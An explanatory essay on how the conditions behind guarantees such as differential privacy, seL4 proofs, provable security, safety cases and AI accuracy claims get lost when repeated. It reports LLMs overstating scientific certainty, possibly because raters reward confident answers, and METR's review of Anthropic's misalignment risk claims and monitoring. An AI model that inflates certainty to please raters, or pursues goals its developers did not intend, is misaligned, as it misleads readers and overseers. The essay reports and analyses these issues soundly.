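In a related study, Belem and colleagues had five models, most of them newer and small, rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They then used another model to judge whether each rewrite expressed more or less certainty than the original. When the models only paraphrased the scientific findings, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it.

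Certainty is hard to measure, and the 129 people who checked a sample of the texts often disagreed. Still, the judging model matched their average view better than a typical individual did. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, had the highest rate on plain requests in the first study and the highest average rate in the second.

The two studies give conflicting evidence about one possible remedy, setting a model's temperature to zero so that it always picks its most probable next token. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend this setting because it reduced the odds of a general conclusion by 76%. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, the equivalent setting consistently increased distortion. The studies used different models and measured different things, so a setting that preserves a finding's scope may not preserve its level of certainty.

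There is less evidence about larger and more recent models. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of medical evidence. In one case it wrote that no randomised trials of an operation existed, but still answered that the operation worked. This finding comes from reading selected answers, so it doesn't give an error rate.

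*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested seven models in September 2026. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 out of 1 for how well the facts in its conclusions matched those of published medical reviews, beating the earlier record of 0.337. The models had to reach conclusions from the evidence themselves, which is harder than summarising a text. A low score could reflect missing facts as well as missing qualifiers.

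### Four causes

Names are one likely cause, because "private" and "certified" had everyday meanings long before researchers gave them technical ones. The "gold standard" sentence is the best experimental evidence, because it made people more confident that their data was protected from hackers without telling them anything about the method. The sentence about Apple and Uber had a similar effect. But everyone who read one of the sentences also read the term "differential privacy", while the comparison group read about no protection at all, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the rest of the sentence. None of these experiments tested the words "certified", "unlearned" or "watermarked".

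Readers can also overlook the conditions attached to a single number. One expert interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of privacy labels, called ε "a Rosetta Stone" for comparing different kinds of differential privacy. But Apple has used an ε of 2 for a single submission from a phone, and VaultGemma has an ε of 2 for a passage of 1,024 tokens. Someone who compared only the numbers would think the two guarantees were equally strong. The evidence for this cause comes from cases like these, not experiments, so it doesn't show how often readers make the mistake. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that numbers improved understanding when they described what could happen to the reader, which suggests that the problem is unexplained numbers.

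The third cause is the incentive to publish or sell. In *Comment on "NIST SP 800-226"*, submitted to the US standards agency NIST, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) warn that organisations could use differential privacy to "privacy wash" their systems without giving people meaningful protection. In the experiments, the six vague sentences didn't persuade people to share more data, but the confusing sample reports did, so companies have mixed incentives to do this.

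Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that press offices have stronger incentives to exaggerate than expert summarisers do, and that chatbots overgeneralise because human raters reward confident answers during training. They didn't test either idea, but Belem and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When they asked models for a New York Times-style report instead of a paraphrase, the share of distorted results rose from 48% to 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 60% to 75% for Gemini 3.1. The models had no commercial incentive to exaggerate, but they reproduced a style people use to attract readers, with phrases such as "scientists have discovered".

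The fourth cause is repetition by people who haven't read the source. The near-identical claims about VaultGemma on two news sites may be an example, since one site may have copied the other or both relied on the same summary. Belem and colleagues came closer to testing repetition by having models paraphrase a text and then paraphrase the result, for five rounds in all. Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. For the scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. Paraphrasing the original each time would have prevented the build-up in the radiology sentences, but not the errors that a single paraphrase introduced.

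## Practices that keep qualifiers attached

People tend to drop a guarantee's conditions when they repeat it, so researchers, engineers and regulators have looked for ways to keep the conditions attached. Most of these practices are voluntary, and few are backed by good evidence that they help readers.

### The conditions behind a privacy claim

A company that sells privacy software may promise that nobody can identify a person in a database that uses it. NIST, the US standards agency, gives this as an example of a claim that organisations need help to think about consistently. In March 2025 it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which arranges the conditions behind a differential privacy claim in a pyramid.

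A differential privacy guarantee can be divided into levels, each of which depends on those below it. The top level contains the privacy budget, ε, and the privacy unit. The middle contains things that can undermine the mathematics, such as errors in the algorithm, weak security and side channels (unintended leaks, for example through the time a program takes to answer). The bottom covers access to the raw data, the threat model and the way the organisation collects data. If someone steals the raw data, the theorem about the published statistics is still true, but it no longer protects the people whose data was stolen.

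Apple's first announcement of differential privacy gave no ε, so it would have failed at the top of the pyramid. The training programs that shuffled their data but reported the ε for Poisson sampling would have failed in the middle.

The guidelines also describe common mistakes, called privacy hazards. In the December 2023 draft, Near and Darais (2023) warn that large values of ε may not provide meaningful privacy, and that guarantees with the same ε aren't directly comparable if their privacy units differ.

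NIST wrote these guidelines mainly for US federal agencies, and nobody has to follow them. It revised the draft after public comments, which probably made the text clearer but doesn't show whether readers judge claims better. Near and Darais hoped that the guidelines would lead to a standard, and then to certification, so that non-experts could trust a system without understanding the details. That would work only if the standard set strict requirements at every level of the pyramid. Otherwise, non-experts would see the word "certified" without the conditions that the pyramid displays.

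### A privacy label

Food packaging lists the same nutrients in the same order, so shoppers can compare products. *We Need a Standard* asked 12 specialists in differential privacy what a similar label should contain. Their answers fell into nine categories:

- the privacy parameters, such as ε and δ
- the privacy unit
- how accurate the results are
- the mechanism that adds the noise
- the algorithm's settings
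- the deployment model, meaning who adds the noise and who sees the raw data
- the results of attacks and audits
- what the guarantee means for an observer's chance of guessing wrongly
- everything else, including the software and any guarantee for groups

Seven of the specialists said people often overlook the privacy unit. One thought a label would push companies to admit that their "user-level" protection applies to each device separately. For someone with a phone, a tablet and a laptop, that could triple ε.

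Even specialists can misread a guarantee when its unit is unclear. *We Need a Standard* describes a data release whose confusing wording led other privacy researchers to think the guarantee was weaker than claimed, until the release's authors published a clarification. Keeping qualifiers attached can therefore also prevent people from underestimating a guarantee.

The specialists disagreed about which values of ε are acceptable. Five favoured 4 or less, two considered values up to 10 reasonable, and one accepted 20 for some complex data. Another suggestion was a letter grade like those for the energy efficiency of appliances. It would be easy to read, but someone would have to set the cutoffs, and a grade based on ε alone would ignore the privacy unit.

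The interviewers suggested a design with a short summary above the technical details, and ten of the specialists liked it. The label is still a proposal, and its designers plan to test it on users. They say nobody yet knows the best way to explain these parameters to the public.

### One label for three guarantees

Most of these categories also apply outside privacy. The sample label below uses the same fields for three different guarantees. The VaultGemma figures are real, but the image classifier and watermark detector are invented.

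| Field | VaultGemma | Image classifier | Watermark detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven property | One unit of training data has a limited effect on the probability of any output | No alteration smaller than the radius changes the answer | The detector rarely flags text written without the key |
| What counts as one | A sequence of 1,024 tokens | One image | One text, tested with one key |
| Numbers | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | ℓ2 radius of 1.16, with up to a 0.1% chance of error | False positive rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
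| Assumptions | The code samples data and adds noise as the proof requires | The computer's rounding errors don't matter | The key is random and secret, and the detector counts repeated phrases once |
| Not covered | Fine-tuning data, users' prompts; weaker for text in several sequences | Whether the answer is right; brightening every pixel by one level | Who did the work; whether unflagged text is human-written |
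| Tests | No matches in about a million random passages, but 7.6% of 14,460 repeated passages completed | Right on 7,000 of 10,000 unaltered photographs | No false flags in 120,000 unmarked texts |

The "not covered" field is the hardest to fill in because no list of exclusions can be complete. The most useful entries are the mistaken conclusions that readers are most likely to draw, which surveys can help identify. For example, because people worry about hackers, a label for a central system should state that the theorem doesn't protect the stored data.

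A label can also be much shorter. CAGE's "policy-certified" and "gate-certified" put the most important condition into the name.

### seL4's list of assumptions

Engineers outside AI have dealt with this problem for longer. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. A helicopter in the US military's HACMS programme used seL4.

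The project's website explains what the proofs establish and lists what they assume. They assume that the hardware and a small amount of assembly code work correctly, and that the kernel started up properly. They also assume that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or controlled by trusted software.

The list is especially explicit about the limits of the proof that programs can't read each other's secrets. It states that the mathematical model leaves out some of the ways information can leak from a real machine. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets by timing processor operations. The theorem was still true, and anyone who had read the list could have known that the theorem didn't rule out such attacks.

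A public list also shows developers what to work on next. The original proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. For some processors, the team later proved that the compiled program matches the code, so users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler. The project also publishes which proofs cover each hardware configuration, because a proof for one processor may not apply to another.

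Nobody forces the project to list its assumptions, though outsiders can inspect the proofs and would probably notice if one were missing. The case for this practice rests on the project's record, not on an experiment with readers. The project also has an unusually suitable audience, since the people who choose a microkernel are mostly engineers with good reasons to read the conditions.

### The dispute over "provable security"

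Cryptographers had a long argument about whether a name can mislead even when every theorem states its conditions. They usually prove a scheme secure by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that seems very hard, such as factoring a large number.

The strength of the conclusion depends on how much extra work the reduction needs. Suppose an attacker can break the scheme in T steps, and the reduction turns this attack into a solution of the hard problem in L × T steps. If solving the problem takes at least W steps, then

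T ≥ W/L.

If W is 2¹²⁸ and L is 1, breaking the scheme is far beyond the reach of any computer. But if L is 2⁶⁰, the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁶⁸ steps. In 2017, researchers used about 2⁶³ computations to break SHA-1, an old method for producing digital fingerprints of files. An attack of 2⁶⁸ steps would take 32 times as many, which is expensive but possible, so the scheme with the larger L has a parameter gap.

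In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that papers on provable security were often confusing and misleading. The theorems depended on unproved assumptions and idealised components, and some reductions were too inefficient to guarantee much at the key sizes people used. Proofs could also be wrong. OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption, had a proof published in 1994, but a gap in it went unnoticed until Victor Shoup found it in 2001. Koblitz and Menezes wanted cryptographers to speak of reductions instead of proofs of security.

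Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, responded in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) after an early version of their paper circulated. He wrote that it felt "ridiculous" to answer such a claim, and accused them of misunderstanding what theoretical research in cryptography had achieved. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007), defending the value of proofs but agreeing that both theorists and practitioners often misunderstand what proofs mean in practice.

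The defenders have a strong case for the method. A cryptographer who wants to prove something must first define what an attacker can do and what counts as a break, which designers without proofs can leave vague. Even an inefficient reduction is some evidence that attackers have no shortcut. But these benefits don't depend on the phrase "provable security", which makes the assumptions easy to forget.

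Cryptographers still use the term "provable security", although Koblitz and Menezes objected to it two decades ago. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had more success with an earlier remedy. They promoted theorems that give an explicit formula for how much security is lost in a reduction, so that engineers can choose keys long enough to compensate. This suggests that once a field is used to a name, adding numbers to a guarantee is easier than renaming it.

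### Safety cases

The dispute over provable security was about single theorems. For an entire system, engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases are well established in nuclear power, railways and defence. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require them from offshore operators too.

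A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each has direct evidence. Diagrams of these arguments often show context and assumptions in separate boxes, connected by lines to the claims they limit.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on patient records and wants to claim that its chatbot won't reveal Alice's record to other patients. The context would include the version of the model and who can use it. The main claim might depend on three others:

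1. **The original model doesn't reveal her record.** Google's theorem supports this, assuming that her details appeared in very few training sequences.
2. **Fine-tuning didn't add her record to the model's memory.** If the hospital used ordinary fine-tuning, it has no guarantee to cite here.
3. **The chatbot can't look up her record for another patient.** The evidence would be a review of the access controls and tests of the software.

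Someone who heard only that the chatbot used "a differentially private model" could easily miss the problem with the second claim. The safety case makes this gap between part and whole visible, because no argument or evidence in it supports that claim.

Regulators in industries like offshore oil can stop an operator that lacks an acceptable safety case, but organisations can still treat the document as a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". People who worked on it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for decades, so they treated the analysis as paperwork.

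### Assurance cards

A safety case describes a system as a whole, but a chatbot can give a well-supported answer to one question and a poor one to the next. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes a "Universal Assurance Card" for each answer. The card would carry one of four verdicts (Certified, Partial, Residue or Abstain) and details such as the scope, the evidence, how recent the information is and where it came from. Each organisation would set its own policy on which cards to accept.

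In one of the paper's examples, a medical system recommends a drug and reports 95% support for its reasoning. But its claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug contradicts the drug's official label, which the system had retrieved. The proposed software would weigh the evidence for and against each claim, and could block the answer. It could also remove the claims that failed and keep the largest part it could certify, which is what "Residue" means.

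The proofs cover only the calculations around the language model. Koomullil states that they can't show that a diagnosis is correct, and that they depend on other AI models to judge whether a passage supports a claim. A patient who saw the word "Certified" might not realise this, so the card could itself lead to overreading.

Some of the underlying methods have promising test results. On a set of questions with planted contradictions, one method caught every contradiction while wrongly blocking 6.4% of the other answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block at least 26.6% of them to catch every contradiction. Koomullil had revised the test's hypotheses before this final run, so the result needs to be repeated on new data. Another method blocked 67% of an agent's unsafe actions, more than the 28% blocked by a simple list of forbidden commands but less than the 95%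 target set in advance.

None of these experiments tested the card. It exists as a written specification, and its completed examples use illustrative numbers.

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. In high-stakes matters, an AI system could give a flat yes or no only if it also supplied grounds that the public could check and challenge. Otherwise, it would have to answer "Undetermined". The third answer is necessary because there is often no procedure that could settle every case with a certified yes or no.

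Suppose someone asks whether a government minister engaged in serious corruption. A certificate might show that payments bought favourable lease terms and exceeded a threshold of $500,000. A citizen could accept the finding and still object to the threshold. Jülich therefore argues that proving something about a system's calculation is never enough to justify its public claim. The argument is philosophical, with no evidence yet about how people would respond to such a system.

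### Review by outsiders

Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system to pass. An outside reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done for Anthropic.

One section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

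METR published another review on 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

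METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Its conclusion might therefore not hold for a more capable model, even if everything else stayed the same. Someone who heard only that "an independent reviewer agreed that the risk is low" would miss this.

Anthropic's report is an argument from evidence, not a formal guarantee, but the same kind of review would help with theorems. A reviewer could confirm that a theorem is true and still find that it doesn't support the advertised claim.

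Outside review also has limits. METR depends on companies to share information, and it can't always publish what it learns. Examples left out of the public version of the October review made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers can't see those examples and have to take METR's judgement on trust.

### Two settlements over accuracy claims

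Consumer protection law binds companies even if they decline an outside review. Two American cases show how it applies to claims about the accuracy of AI products, though neither case involved a formal guarantee.

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. The company claimed that the tool was over 98% accurate on all types of text, according to *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or adjusted to classify only academic writing, while customers used it for marketing text. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time, slightly better than chance.

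If the tool was much more accurate on academic writing, this was a unit gap, because the company applied a figure for one population of texts to another. The FTC also alleged that Workado lacked reliable evidence for the 98% figure.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the FTC approved the final order 3–0 on 28 August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, notify customers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC.

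The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. This is the closest either case comes to forcing a company to attach a qualifier, because customers would see the claim and its basis together. The order generally lasts 20 years. In January 2026 the FTC's case page still listed the matter as "Pending", although it also recorded the final order's approval.

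The other case concerned Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised two figures for how often its software made things up. It put the "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and the "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two rates are equal, so a hospital could tell the claims apart only if it knew how Pieces defined "critical" and "severe".

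The rate also needs a unit. Pieces had said its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the limit was one severe error per 100,000 summaries, the software could have made up to 54 severe errors. If it was one per 100,000 statements, and each summary contained 20 statements, it could have made about 1,080.

The Texas attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate" and reached a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. As Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains, the company must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. Pieces paid no money and denied wrongdoing.

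Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was accurate and that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement runs for five years, until 2029, but the state can end it on request after the first year. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025.

Both settlements bind only the companies that signed them, whereas the EU's marking rules apply to providers of generative AI in general. The settlements also resolved allegations without a court deciding what had happened. US law covers misleading claims as well as false ones, so an advertisement could break it by describing a true theorem too broadly, though neither case tested this.

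Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, after deciding that the complaint failed to meet the law's requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. But it still acts against companies it believes have misdescribed their products. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms paid $930,000 over claims about their "Active Listening" AI marketing service.

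### Costs and evidence

A company could state every condition on a theorem in its terms of service and leave its customers no better informed, because they may not read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

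A short, standard format seems to work better. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues tested several formats on 764 people, who found information faster and more accurately in standardised ones than in ordinary privacy policies. This is the best evidence for the kind of label the differential privacy specialists wanted, but the study was about how companies share data, which is easier to understand than ε. Some of the ordinary policies were "layered", with a summary before the full text, so the two-layer design needs its own test.

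Labels can also be inaccurate. *We Need a Standard* cites studies that found Apple's app privacy labels were sometimes misleading and hard to locate. Labels for formal guarantees could be easier to check, because a specialist with the code and settings can recalculate ε. Without that access, the specialist would have to reverse-engineer the software, as Tang and colleagues did with Apple's.

seL4's list and industrial safety cases have years of use behind them, but that is different from a controlled test of whether readers draw better conclusions. The differential privacy label and the assurance card are still proposals. Among the ways of explaining a guarantee, the numerical descriptions of ε that Nanayakkara and colleagues tested have the most direct support.

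Companies may still worry that stating limits will send customers to rivals that state none. A text detector advertised as "98% accurate" looks better than one whose maker admits that it misses short texts and paraphrases. A label that only some companies use could make this worse by making candid companies look less safe than their rivals.

The available evidence suggests that stating a guarantee's limits hurts companies less than they might fear. Explaining ε in numbers didn't put people off sharing data, and a randomised trial of health press releases (Adams and colleagues, 2019) found no sign that careful wording reduced news coverage. Neither study measured sales against a competitor making bolder claims. Where such competition is strong, voluntary labels probably need support from rules like those in the Workado order, which make unsupported claims risky for companies.
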